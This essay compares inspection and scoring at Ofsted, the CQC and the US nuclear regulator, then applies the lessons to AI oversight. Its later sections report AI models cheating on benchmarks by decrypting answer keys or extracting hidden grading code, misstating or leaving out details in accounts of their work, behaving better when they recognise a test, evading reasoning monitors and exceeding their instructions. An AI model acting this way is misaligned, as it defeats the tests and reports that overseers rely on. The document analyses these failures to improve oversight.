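Gaming an inspection takes little effort relative to the benefit, because a few extra staff and a coach trip over two days might improve a grade that lasts about four years. By contrast, a school that off-rolls pupils to improve its results has to do it again the following year. An AI regulator could make staging an inspection less worthwhile by visiting often and at irregular intervals.

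Gaming scores harms pupils more directly than gaming inspections does. A pupil pushed out of school before GCSEs may lose a place in mainstream education, while one sent on an outdoor course during inspection week misses a few lessons. Misleading inspectors does its harm later, if a school with serious problems gets neither help nor closer scrutiny. Narrowing the curriculum may well do more harm than either, because it affects what every pupil learns all year, and both inspections and scores can cause it.

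Score gaming is also easier to find afterwards, because it leaves a pattern in the records. Ofsted could use the school census to identify unusual losses of pupils without visiting any schools. Jacob and Levitt, whom Jones and colleagues cite, looked for strange patterns in Chicago pupils' test answers and found signs that teachers had altered answers in 4 to 5 per cent of classes. A staged inspection may leave no such pattern, but staff and pupils know about it. AI inspectors would therefore need a safe way for a company's employees to contact them before and after a visit. Employees could not report everything, however, because a model might behave differently under test without anyone at the company knowing.

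Nobody knows how much inspection gaming goes undetected. In January 2012 Ofsted said that people had raised "only a handful" of concerns about misrepresentation in over 5,500 inspections the previous year. Around the same time, 10 per cent of the English heads who replied to Jones and colleagues said that their latest data had made the school look better than it was. If the same was true at 5,500 inspected schools, there were 550 cases. Even if "a handful" meant ten, Ofsted would have heard about fewer than 2 per cent of them. The calculation is rough, because flattering data may not amount to misconduct and the heads who replied may not be typical.

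An inspectorate could better estimate how often schools game inspections by returning without notice to a random sample of schools a few weeks later, much as colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings. It could compare who was teaching, which pupils were present and how the lessons went on the two visits. Until someone does this, counts of known cases will probably make inspections look harder to game than they are.

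## Regulators that moved between judgement and scores

Regulators that lose confidence in one method sometimes switch to another. The American nuclear regulator replaced broad assessments with measured thresholds. In England, the CQC adopted scores and then decided to drop them. Ofsted tightened its rule for deciding grades, then announced 13 months later that it would loosen the rule.

### Grades for nuclear plants

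The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once graded American reactors A, B or C twice a year. The lowest grade, C, meant acceptable, so no reactor could fail. Three Mile Island had received Bs before its 1979 accident, the worst in American nuclear history, as Lochbaum recalls in *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016). Lochbaum wrote it for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group.

After the accident, the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 18 to 24 months, its staff rated each plant 1, 2 or 3 in four to seven broad areas, and even a 3 meant acceptable. In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, Lochbaum (2014) objects that each review covered so much material that assessors could pick examples to support whatever they already thought of a plant. Owners could also dismiss old examples as out of date.

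Low ratings could put a plant on a watch list, but the NRC then did little beyond monitoring it. Dresden, in Illinois, was on the list for nearly eight of SALP's last ten years. While SALP was in force, more than three dozen reactors had to shut for over a year each to fix accumulated safety problems. *Time* magazine put the problems at one plant, Millstone, on its cover in March 1996, and the NRC started work on a replacement for SALP.

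The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) first proposal mostly replaced numerical scores with colours, and the commissioners shelved it. Staff started again in 1998 with a four-day workshop for hundreds of inspectors, industry representatives, state officials and campaigners. Staff tested the resulting Reactor Oversight Process at six reactors, and the NRC extended it nationwide in April 2000.

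### How the action matrix works

The process combines performance indicators with inspection findings. Every quarter, plant owners report 17 indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. A reactor with four unplanned shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 4 × 7,000/8,000, or 3.5. The findings come from inspectors, some of whom work permanently at the plant. Each indicator and finding gets a colour, which NRC's *ROP Framework* defines as follows.

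| Colour | Performance indicator | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Within the expected range | Very low safety significance |
| White | Outside the expected range, but safety objectives still met | Low to moderate significance |
| Yellow | Objectives met, with a minimal reduction in the safety margin | Substantial significance |
| Red | Significant reduction in the safety margin | High significance |

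According to Lochbaum, the NRC set the threshold between green and white so that 95 per cent of reactors would have been green on their past performance. It based the other thresholds largely on risk. Inspectors identify the findings that clearly add little risk, and the NRC analyses the rest in more detail.

The NRC then uses all the colours to place each reactor in one of the five columns of its action matrix. A reactor with only green stays in the first column and gets the ordinary programme of inspections. As other colours appear, it moves to the right, and each column requires a stronger response from the NRC. Regional offices manage the second and third columns, for example by sending extra inspectors. Senior managers at headquarters become involved in the fourth and fifth. A reactor in the fifth column must shut down until its owner has sufficiently corrected the problems.

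The NRC therefore uses a rule to decide how closely to examine a plant, and inspectors carry out the examination. They also check the accuracy of the indicators that owners report. The NRC fines owners less often than it used to, reserving fines for offences such as wilful misreporting and discrimination against workers who raise safety concerns. An AI regulator that relied on companies' own test results would need similar protection for its sources of information.

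### Pilgrim and Davis-Besse

The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts was put in the fourth column in September 2015 because of three white findings and nothing worse. Inspectors then looked more closely and found major problems, according to an NRC commissioner writing in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). The commissioner opposed a proposal to let only yellow or red findings move a plant to another column, which would have kept Pilgrim in the first column.

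SALP's assessors could have decided that three minor findings did not matter much, whereas the matrix required the NRC to follow them up. However, the commissioner chose Pilgrim to support an argument, and one case doesn't show how often inspectors follow up white findings and discover nothing important.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows the danger of relying on the colours. Every colour for the plant was green in the first quarter of 2002, and the NRC believed it was the best performer in the Midwest. The plant shut down that quarter and stayed shut for over two years while workers repaired the results of neglect. The NRC calculated that it had come closer to a meltdown than any American reactor since Three Mile Island. The owner admitted putting production ahead of safety. Neither the indicators nor the inspectors' findings in the matrix had revealed a problem. An AI regulator that used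 test scores to decide where to investigate could similarly overlook a company with uniformly good results, which is another reason to make some checks at random.

Under SALP, nearly two reactors a year began shutdowns that lasted more than a year, compared with a total of two in the first 16 years of the new process. Lochbaum concedes that the drop could mean the NRC had become less strict, but thinks owners may have understood its expectations better and corrected faults sooner. The NRC notes that plants' performance had been rising steadily for about a decade before the change, so they might have improved anyway.

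On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for revisions that, together with other recent and proposed changes, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but teams from the regional offices will visit less. Inspectors will do some of their work remotely and document fewer findings of very low significance.

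The NRC argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that some inspections find very little. But inspections may find little because owners expect them and take care. The commissioner warned in 2019 that plants perform worse when the NRC oversees them less, and that even minor findings can be early signs of larger problems. It is too soon to know who was right. The commissioner also opposed a proposal to rely on the owners' computer models of accident risk instead of the NRC's own. The equivalent for an AI regulator would be to keep its own tests and understand them well enough to modify them.

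### Adding up the quality of care

In late 2023 the CQC began using one framework for every service it inspects, from care homes to hospitals, hoping to make its judgements simpler and more consistent. It divided its five questions about each service, such as whether it is safe, into 34 "quality statements" on topics such as infection control. For each statement, inspectors scored up to six kinds of evidence, including observation and feedback from staff. A score of 1 meant significant shortfalls, 2 some shortfalls, 3 a good standard and 4 an exceptional one.

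The CQC's *How we reach a rating* explains how these scores became a rating. In its example, a service scored 3, 2, 3 and 3 for four kinds of evidence about infection control. The total was 11 out of a possible 16, or 69 per cent, which the CQC converted back into a score using fixed bands.

| Percentage | Score for a quality statement | Rating for one of the five questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 38 | 1 | Inadequate |
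| 39 to 62 | 2 | Requires improvement |
| 63 to 87 | 3 | Good |
| Over 87 | 4 | Outstanding |

Infection control therefore scores 3. It is one of eight statements about safety, and the eight scores add up to 21 out of 32, or 66 per cent, so the service is rated good for safety. If one more statement had scored 2 instead of 3, the result would have been 62.5 per cent, which falls between two of the published bands. A separate rule stopped a service from being rated good on a question if any statement scored 1, and from being rated outstanding if any scored 1 or 2.

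The CQC's scoring method could hide a serious fault. If inspectors saw significant shortfalls and scored observation 1, but scored four other kinds of evidence 3 each, the total would be 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent, and the statement would score 3. The rule against low scores would not apply, because it covers only the scores for whole statements. Inspectors could set aside the total in some circumstances, such as when the CQC had served a formal warning.

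The CQC rated more than 96 services, about a tenth of those it assessed, as good even though they had broken the regulations. The figure comes from *Review of CQC's single assessment framework and its implementation* (Richards, 2024), which the CQC's board commissioned. Under the previous method, a service that breached a fundamental standard could not be rated good. An AI regulator that averaged its safety tests could make the same mistake by letting good results on bias and privacy outweigh a failure on weapons.

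Small changes could also have large effects near a threshold. A care home might score 3, 3, 2 and 2 on four of the five statements about caring. If its evidence scores on the fifth were 2, 2 and 3, they would come to 58 per cent and convert to a 2. The home would have 12 points out of 20 for caring and be rated "requires improvement". If better staff feedback raised one of the evidence scores from 2 to 3, the fifth statement would rise to 3 and the total to 13, and the rating would become "good". A similar improvement elsewhere might not change the rating, so a manager who understood the sums would know where to concentrate, much as schools focus on pupils just below a pass mark.

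Old scores also made ratings misleading. Inspectors usually examined only some of the statements and filled in the rest from the last rating, which could be years old. Suppose they examine three of the eight safety statements at a home that previously required improvement, and find all three good. Those three score 3 each and the other five keep their old 2s, so the total is 19 out of 32 and the home still requires improvement. If a home previously rated good drops to 2 on the same three statements, its total is 21 and it stays good. AI regulators would have the same problem if they carried scores over from one version of a model to the next.

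### Arithmetic, software and staff

Richards found almost no support for the scores among the CQC's staff. One person called them a "pseudoscience", and staff complained that the method prevented them from judging a question as a whole. They also saw a risk of gaming to get the "right" rating. Inspectors could do this by deciding on a rating first and then choosing scores that produced it. A formula offers little protection against an inspector's bias if the inspector supplies all the numbers and knows how they add up.

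These opinions call for some caution. Experts in the experiments on prediction often did worse than formulas, so an expert's dislike of a formula is weak evidence that it is inaccurate. Richards had also been the CQC's chief inspector of hospitals under the earlier system. The faults in the arithmetic are better evidence because anyone can check them, but the CQC could have corrected some of them without giving up scores, for example by preventing any service that broke the regulations from being rated good.

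Richards also compared about 150 general practices rated under the old method with about 150 rated under the new one, and reported major differences. This is the closest any of the three regulators came to a direct comparison of methods. But the two groups were made up of different practices, so some of the differences may reflect the quality of their care, and the comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate.

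Many of the CQC's troubles had other causes. It had reorganised its staff, introduced new software and adopted the new framework in a single programme. The Homecare Association (2024), which represents homecare providers, quotes Richards's conclusion that all three had failed. Uploading evidence took so long that it could delay a report by several months, and the CQC completed only 1,379 inspections between December 2023 and September 2024. The CQC had too few inspectors for hospitals and general practices, partly because the health service paid better. A separate review by Dash, which drew on interviews with more than 300 people, found significant failings in how the CQC worked. After reading the review's interim findings in July 2024, the health secretary concluded that the CQC was not fit for purpose, according to a statement to the UK Parliament.

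Delays in registering new providers support this wider explanation. Between June 2022 and May 2024, the share of applications waiting more than ten weeks rose from 23 to 62 per cent, although registration involves no quality ratings. Demand grew by about a third over roughly the same period. *Independent IT review* (Gill, 2025) describes how poor software hampered the framework's introduction.

The CQC's assessments of local councils help to show which problems came from the scoring and which from the software. Dedicated teams of about 14 people carried out these assessments without the new computer system, yet inspectors still found that the scoring could lead them towards ratings they thought wrong. So the software probably caused much of the delay, while the scoring caused problems of its own. The two also made each other worse, because inspectors had to upload every extra kind of evidence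 they scored.

### Back to professional judgement

The CQC stopped scoring individual kinds of evidence on 2 December 2024. Inspectors then used professional judgement to score each quality statement, and a formula still added up the scores, according to a later version of CQC's *How we reach a rating*. The software did not yet support the change, so CQC staff had to use a workaround to record their findings.

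In March 2026 the CQC committed to removing scores altogether. CQC's *Our initial response to our public consultation* (2026) says that inspectors will rate each of the five questions "holistically", after reviewing all the evidence about it. Separate frameworks for different kinds of care will describe what each rating looks like, and inspectors will get more training so that they rate consistently. About 80 per cent of respondents to the consultation supported the changes to inspection and rating. But the CQC may be making a mistake by ending formal judgements on anything narrower than the five questions, because research on expert judgement suggests that separate ratings are useful even when a person makes the final decision.

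The consultation drew 1,703 responses, including many from people who provide care. Cavadino, a care consultant, celebrated the "victory" of inspectors' judgement over scoring in a commentary (Cavadino and Grant, 2026). The change is evidently popular, but organisations facing inspection might welcome a method because it is fairer or because they can influence it more easily.

The new method is not yet in general use. The CQC spent the summer of 2026 piloting draft frameworks in every sector and was still designing the software to support them, according to its *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services*. It plans to explore whether AI could reduce delays and make its decisions more consistent. By late August it had completed 9,646 assessments, passing its target of 9,000 a month before the deadline. It had not yet brought in the new frameworks, so it must have found ways to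 work faster without abandoning scores.

### Ofsted and the cost of a single word

Ofsted's inspectors have always decided its grades, but it has repeatedly changed what they look at. In 2019 it reduced the weight of exam data and focused on the curriculum, with inspectors carrying out "deep dives" into how a school taught particular subjects. This change gave schools less to gain from drilling pupils for exams, though they could presumably prepare for a deep dive too, for instance by coaching the teacher in charge of each subject.

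Each school still got a single overall grade. Ruth Perry, the head of a primary school in Reading, took her own life in January 2023 while waiting for Ofsted to publish a report that downgraded her school from outstanding to inadequate. A coroner later ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death. Inspectors had rated the school good in most areas but found its leadership inadequate because of failings in safeguarding, and the leadership rating determined the overall grade. Ofsted's rule let one fault decide a whole school's grade, which was the opposite problem to the CQC's averages, where a serious fault could be hidden.

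Ofsted stopped giving overall grades in September 2024 but kept grades for separate areas. Chantler-Hicks reports in *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* that inspectors then rated more schools good or outstanding in most of those areas. The figures alone can't show whether schools improved, Ofsted visited better ones, or inspectors became more lenient.

Fear also affects how schools behave. The University of Birmingham's *Ofsted Report Cards* draws on 435 publications and discussions with 48 participants, including representatives of schools and inspectorates. It describes "pervasive fear and performative compliance", and recommends separating inspection results from punishment and updating grades promptly after improvements. A head teacher who expects a bad grade to end their career has a strong reason to hide problems that an inspector could help solve.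 AI companies may also hide faults if admitting one threatens the whole business, so a regulator could give them a short period to correct faults they disclose themselves.

### Report cards and their first year

Ofsted introduced report cards on 10 November 2025. After complaints about the wording, it gave some grades milder names. Schools Week's *Ofsted report cards* explains that "causing concern", for example, became "urgent improvement". Ofsted also replaced "best fit" grading with "secure fit", under which a school had to meet every standard for a grade. Its stated reason, quoted in Tes, was to keep grades "as consistent as possible".

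Exam results mattered again. One expected standard was that pupils' results be broadly in line with national averages. Tes' *Ofsted* (2025) reports that Ofsted added the word "typically" to this standard after pilots in 115 schools, partly because results can mislead when a year group is very small. Ofsted also gave inspectors more information about each school's pupils, such as how many were disadvantaged, and abolished deep dives.

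In the first year of Ofsted's report cards, schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to lose marks for achievement and for attendance and behaviour, according to Chantler-Hicks's *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* (2026), which covers more than 3,000 inspections. In London, 51 per cent of schools got one of the top two grades for leadership, compared with 20 per cent in the rest of England, Greensheets' *‘Enough is enough’ says Oliver, as Ofsted annual report published* (2026) reports. For inclusion, which concerns how well schools serve pupils who face barriers, the figures were 61 and 32 per cent.

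Whittaker (2026) reports in *'Considerable' regional differences in Ofsted performance* that Ofsted's chief inspector treats the regional gaps in inspection grades as evidence of unequal opportunity. That is plausible for achievement, where inspectors can compare exam results. Leadership is harder to measure, so inspectors in different regions might also be applying different standards. An earlier study found that inspectors working outside their home region graded no differently, but it predates report cards. Ofsted could test whether standards differ now by swapping inspectors between London and the North West.

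Parents also learned less about individual schools from the report cards than ministers had promised. Roberts (2026) found in Tes that only 5 per cent of schools had grades showing both strengths and weaknesses. This may be because schools that do one thing well usually do the rest well too, but it could also be a halo effect, which Ofsted had suspected in its study of lessons.

None of these figures shows whether two inspectors would give the same school the same grades. Inspectors' own opinions are available, but they are a poor substitute for measuring that agreement. *New Ofsted framework has increased workload, say inspectors* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) covers a survey in which about half of full-time inspectors thought the quality of inspections had improved, and three in five said their burden had grown.

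Heads remained under strain after the overall grade was removed. In September 2026, a union leader called for "urgent relief" after reports that inspections were harming heads' health (Chantler-Hicks, *Lucy Powell planning changes at Ofsted 'within months'*, 2026). Powell, the education secretary, told MPs in November that the consequences of inspection needed to change (Tes, *Powell*, 2026), which suggests that the wording of grades was only part of the problem.

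On 8 December 2026, Powell announced that Ofsted would move from "secure fit" to "secure judgment". *Powell announces raft of Ofsted inspection changes* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that inspectors will have more freedom in deciding grades and will pay more attention to a school's circumstances. Ofsted adopted the strict "secure fit" rule for consistency, and is relaxing it without having published a measurement of how consistent it made the grades. *Ofsted scraps rigid 'secure-fit' inspections* (Tes, 2026) reports that Ofsted will also stop inspecting in the week before Christmas, in the last week of the summer term and during national primary school tests. This will give staff some relief but make inspections slightly easier to predict.

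### What a change of method can prove

All three regulators changed their methods after a serious failure. A regulator in crisis is likely to improve somewhat whatever it does next, just as a school's results often recover after an unusually bad year. The regulators also changed staffing, the frequency of assessments or the consequences of a bad verdict at the same time. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore can't show whether judgement or scoring works better.

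Single cases can still show that a particular safeguard is not enough. Davis-Besse shows that a plant can have green ratings throughout and still be close to disaster. In the CQC's ratings, adding up scores could produce a good rating despite a breach of the regulations. These cases do not establish how often such failures happen, or whether another method would have avoided them.

The regulators also differed in how easily they could measure what they oversaw. An unplanned shutdown means much the same at every nuclear plant, and engineers can estimate how much it adds to the risk of an accident. Kindness in a care home is harder to measure. AI oversight includes both kinds of problem. A regulator could set thresholds for security breaches, for example, but would find it harder to set them for a company's willingness to delay a profitable release.

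A regulator could learn much more by using both methods on the same places. During its pilots, the CQC could send two teams to each service, one to score it and one to judge it as a whole, and then see which team's verdict better predicted complaints and injuries over the following year. To find out which method is harder to game, it would also have to attach consequences to the verdicts, which the Danish hospital trial did not do. It could tell a randomly chosen half of the services that the score would decide their published rating, and the other half that the inspectors' judgement would. An AI regulator could run the same trial on companies' products before committing to either method.

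## How benchmark scores and human ratings of AI are gamed

AI developers already compete on computed benchmark scores and on public votes for which of two models gave the better answer. Both people and models can game these measures, but a misleading score isn't always a sign of gaming. Four problems can make a benchmark score misleading, and an overseer needs a different check for each.

| Problem | Why the score misleads | What would reveal it |
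|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | The model has had access to the answers | New questions of the same kind |
| Choosing the best of many attempts | The developer publishes its luckiest result | Scoring the chosen model again |
| Training narrowly for the test | The model has improved only at tasks like those in the test | Different tasks that need the same ability |
| Saturation | Models get nearly everything right, so the score can't show further progress | Harder questions |

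Saturation can come from honest progress, so it is a limit of the test and not a form of gaming.

### Leaked answers

BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the test's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions on GitHub, so a model can come across them while searching.

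Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked how much this had helped Claude Opus 4.6. Its detection software flagged 11 questions that a group of AI agents working together had answered by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent, a loss of three questions out of 1,266. However, an earlier version of the software had missed some leaks, and the new one may have too. Leaks into training data are harder to correct for, because the developer usually has no version of the model that was trained without the answers.

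A model can also search for the answers to a test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer.

The model's score therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. An evaluator who counts every such task as a failure assumes that the model could have done none of them honestly, while one who counts them all as successes assumes that it could have done them all. Anthropic's reruns suggest that a model may be able to do some of these tasks without cheating but not others. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Even when a score is computed, people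 must decide what counts as cheating. OpenAI also had to approve METR's summary before publication, a condition that an inspectorate should not accept.

### The best of 27 attempts

On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53 per cent of their contests.

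In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten models between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories, which may not have known they could ask for them.

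Private testing can raise a company's score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some versions will be lucky. If N equally good versions each have a standard error of s points, the best will on average look better than it is by

inflation = s × m,

where m is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, a company that tests 27 equally good versions can therefore expect its best to look about 20 points better than it really is.

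Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. The published margins of roughly 20 points either way imply a standard error of about 11 if they are 95 per cent intervals, so chance can easily produce a 17-point gap. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

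In practice, a company's versions differ in quality, so some of its gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is real. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The highest-scoring of 27 versions will then appear about 28 points better than the average version. About half of that difference will be real, and the other half will be measurement error.

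Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta or Google gained. They also describe their simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. They acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. Their statistical argument still holds wherever a company can choose among noisy results.

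They recommend that the site publish every score and limit private tests, perhaps to three versions at a time. With three equally good versions, the inflation in the example falls to about 8 points. But a company could test three more the following week, so publishing every score matters more. The site could also remove the effect of luck by rescoring the version a company chooses, using only votes cast after the choice.

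Inspection has the same weakness if companies choose their inspectors. A company that could commission several inspections and publish only the most favourable report would gain most when inspectors disagree widely. The formula suggests that holistic judgement could be more vulnerable than a precise test, unless the regulator appoints the inspectors and publishes all their verdicts.

### Training for the test

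A developer can train a model for a test without seeing any of its questions. Truong and colleagues distinguish leaked questions from training for the type of task. Keeping individual questions secret does not prevent the latter. For instance, a company that knows a benchmark uses English multiple-choice questions can train its model on thousands of similar questions.

Singh and colleagues measured how much training on data from Chatbot Arena could help. When they raised the share of this data from zero to 70 per cent, while keeping the total amount of training the same, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Performance on other tasks improved little. As a measure of general ability, the ArenaHard result would therefore greatly overstate the improvement, although customers who ask similar questions might still have benefited.

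Large companies have more of this data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable parameters had received 30 per cent between them. Companies also collect more users' questions with each private version they test. The estimates don't show how much of the data companies actually trained on.

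### When the test runs out

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn its way around unfamiliar environments, and 100 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench. These tests can no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a better model. But the mathematics score reflects real ability, because the model had also helped solve long-standing open problems, whose answers nobody could have leaked.

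Most benchmarks now saturate within months, according to a podcast by the research group Epoch AI. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, argues that even a benchmark that is saturated on release is useful, because it shows that AI can already do those tasks. That is true for someone who wants to know what AI can do, but a regulator that has to compare two models, or notice that one has become less safe, needs a test on which scores can still differ.

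High scores can also hide differences that matter for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material it reads, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. This gain of less than four percentage points reduced the attacks' success rate 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Overseers should therefore examine the remaining failures before deciding that a safety test is no longer needed.

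Replacing a saturated test can introduce a bias in favour of the newest model. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and another from prompts designed to get past the safety training of earlier models. Suppose two models are equally safe and each fails on 10 per cent of prompts, but not the same ones. If testers keep only the prompts on which the older model failed, that model will score zero and the newer one might score 90 per cent. OpenAI notes that its older models should be expected to score lower on the second set, and it took half the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in training. Such tests are good for checking whether a company has fixed old faults, but they can exaggerate how much safer its new model is.

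### Votes for length and style

People who vote on AI answers respond to style as well as correctness. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on Chatbot Arena, showed this in *Does Style Matter?* (2024) by adding each answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type to the statistical model that turns votes into scores. Length had the largest effect. Once they allowed for style, some small models, including GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the adjustment may also have removed credit for some real quality.

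A developer can exploit such preferences by training its model to write in the style voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. The gains Singh and colleagues produced with Arena data could partly reflect this, since a model trained on the data learns what the site's users ask.

Unlike inspectors, most of these voters have no training for the task, and they may ask questions whose answers they don't know. They can vote after a few seconds without giving reasons, and nobody asks them to look again. Chatbot Arena also combines their votes with a formula, so it is closer to metric scoring based on human impressions than to holistic judgement. Its weaknesses show that quick human opinions are easy to influence, but they provide little evidence about careful ones.

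### Persuasive wrong answers

Developers also use people's ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they preferred. If people sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to a clumsily worded correct one, the model can learn to give convincing wrong answers.

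Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models in this way and gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for computer programs. The models were small by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. The researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone, so rewarding approval was enough to produce this effect.

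More recent models also give misleading accounts of their work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests that a researcher ran in November 2026 to tempt models to cheat. Automatic graders marked some answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. After skimming the model's descriptions of its solutions, the researcher thought the graders were faulty. A closer look showed that the graders were right and that the model had misstated the numbers its code used.

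OpenAI reported a related problem that month in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the highlights quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Neither case shows that training on human approval was the cause. Both suggest that an examiner should check a model's account of its work against the underlying evidence, as inspectors should with a headteacher's account of a school.

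### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort benchmarks and inspections in the same way, because both assume that a model behaves the same when tested as it does elsewhere. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. A year later, developers themselves describe the problem as a serious limit on what their safety tests can show. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

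Because a model may not mention that it has recognised a test, Anthropic examines its internal activity as well as its words. An investigator looks for signs of test awareness in each transcript of a safety audit, and a second AI model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the awareness to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the results from the company's November system card:

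| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Awareness may be more common than these figures, which leave out transcripts in which the model seemed to recognise the test but didn't change its behaviour. The trade news site Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. The two companies' figures aren't comparable because they come from different tests and definitions.

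cheema objects that Anthropic's figures don't show how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is a fair criticism. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway is no problem for an overseer, whereas one that recognises a few and behaves better in them will look safer than it is.

The researcher peralice, who tested Fable 5.2, a version of the same model as Mythos 5.2, tried to measure the effect directly. In one test environment, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the figure fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the result very tentative, because the work took only a couple of days and the test was an obvious trap. But the method is simple,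 and an overseer could apply it to hundreds of tasks.

Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts in about 10 per cent of runs across the researcher's whole benchmark, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. However, it did exploit a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task. The researcher tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps. If so, a benchmark made of such traps would show a large improvement in honesty that customers would not see.

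OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra defines "verbalized metagaming" as written reasoning by the model about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI looks for both only in the model's written reasoning.

In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz argues that the similar scores are a bad sign, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

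A model can misbehave more often than its predecessor in ordinary tasks and still get the same test score if it recognises more of the tests. If one model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, recognises 40 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those it recognises, testers will see it misbehave in 6 per cent of tests. If its successor misbehaves in 30 per cent of ordinary tasks but recognises 80 per cent of tests, they will see 6 per cent again. Equal scores therefore can't rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra is less safe than its predecessor, though this example isn't evidence that it is. Mowshowitz goes further than the evidence when he suggests assuming that, unless OpenAI changes course, its future models will always know when they are being tested.

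The same doubt applies to apparent successes. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what its instructions allowed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the company's products, did so 48 per cent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests measured different things, so the smaller improvement doesn't disprove the larger one. The second result is still the better guide to how the model will behave in use, because tasks taken from everyday work give it fewer clues that it is being tested. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing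 no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

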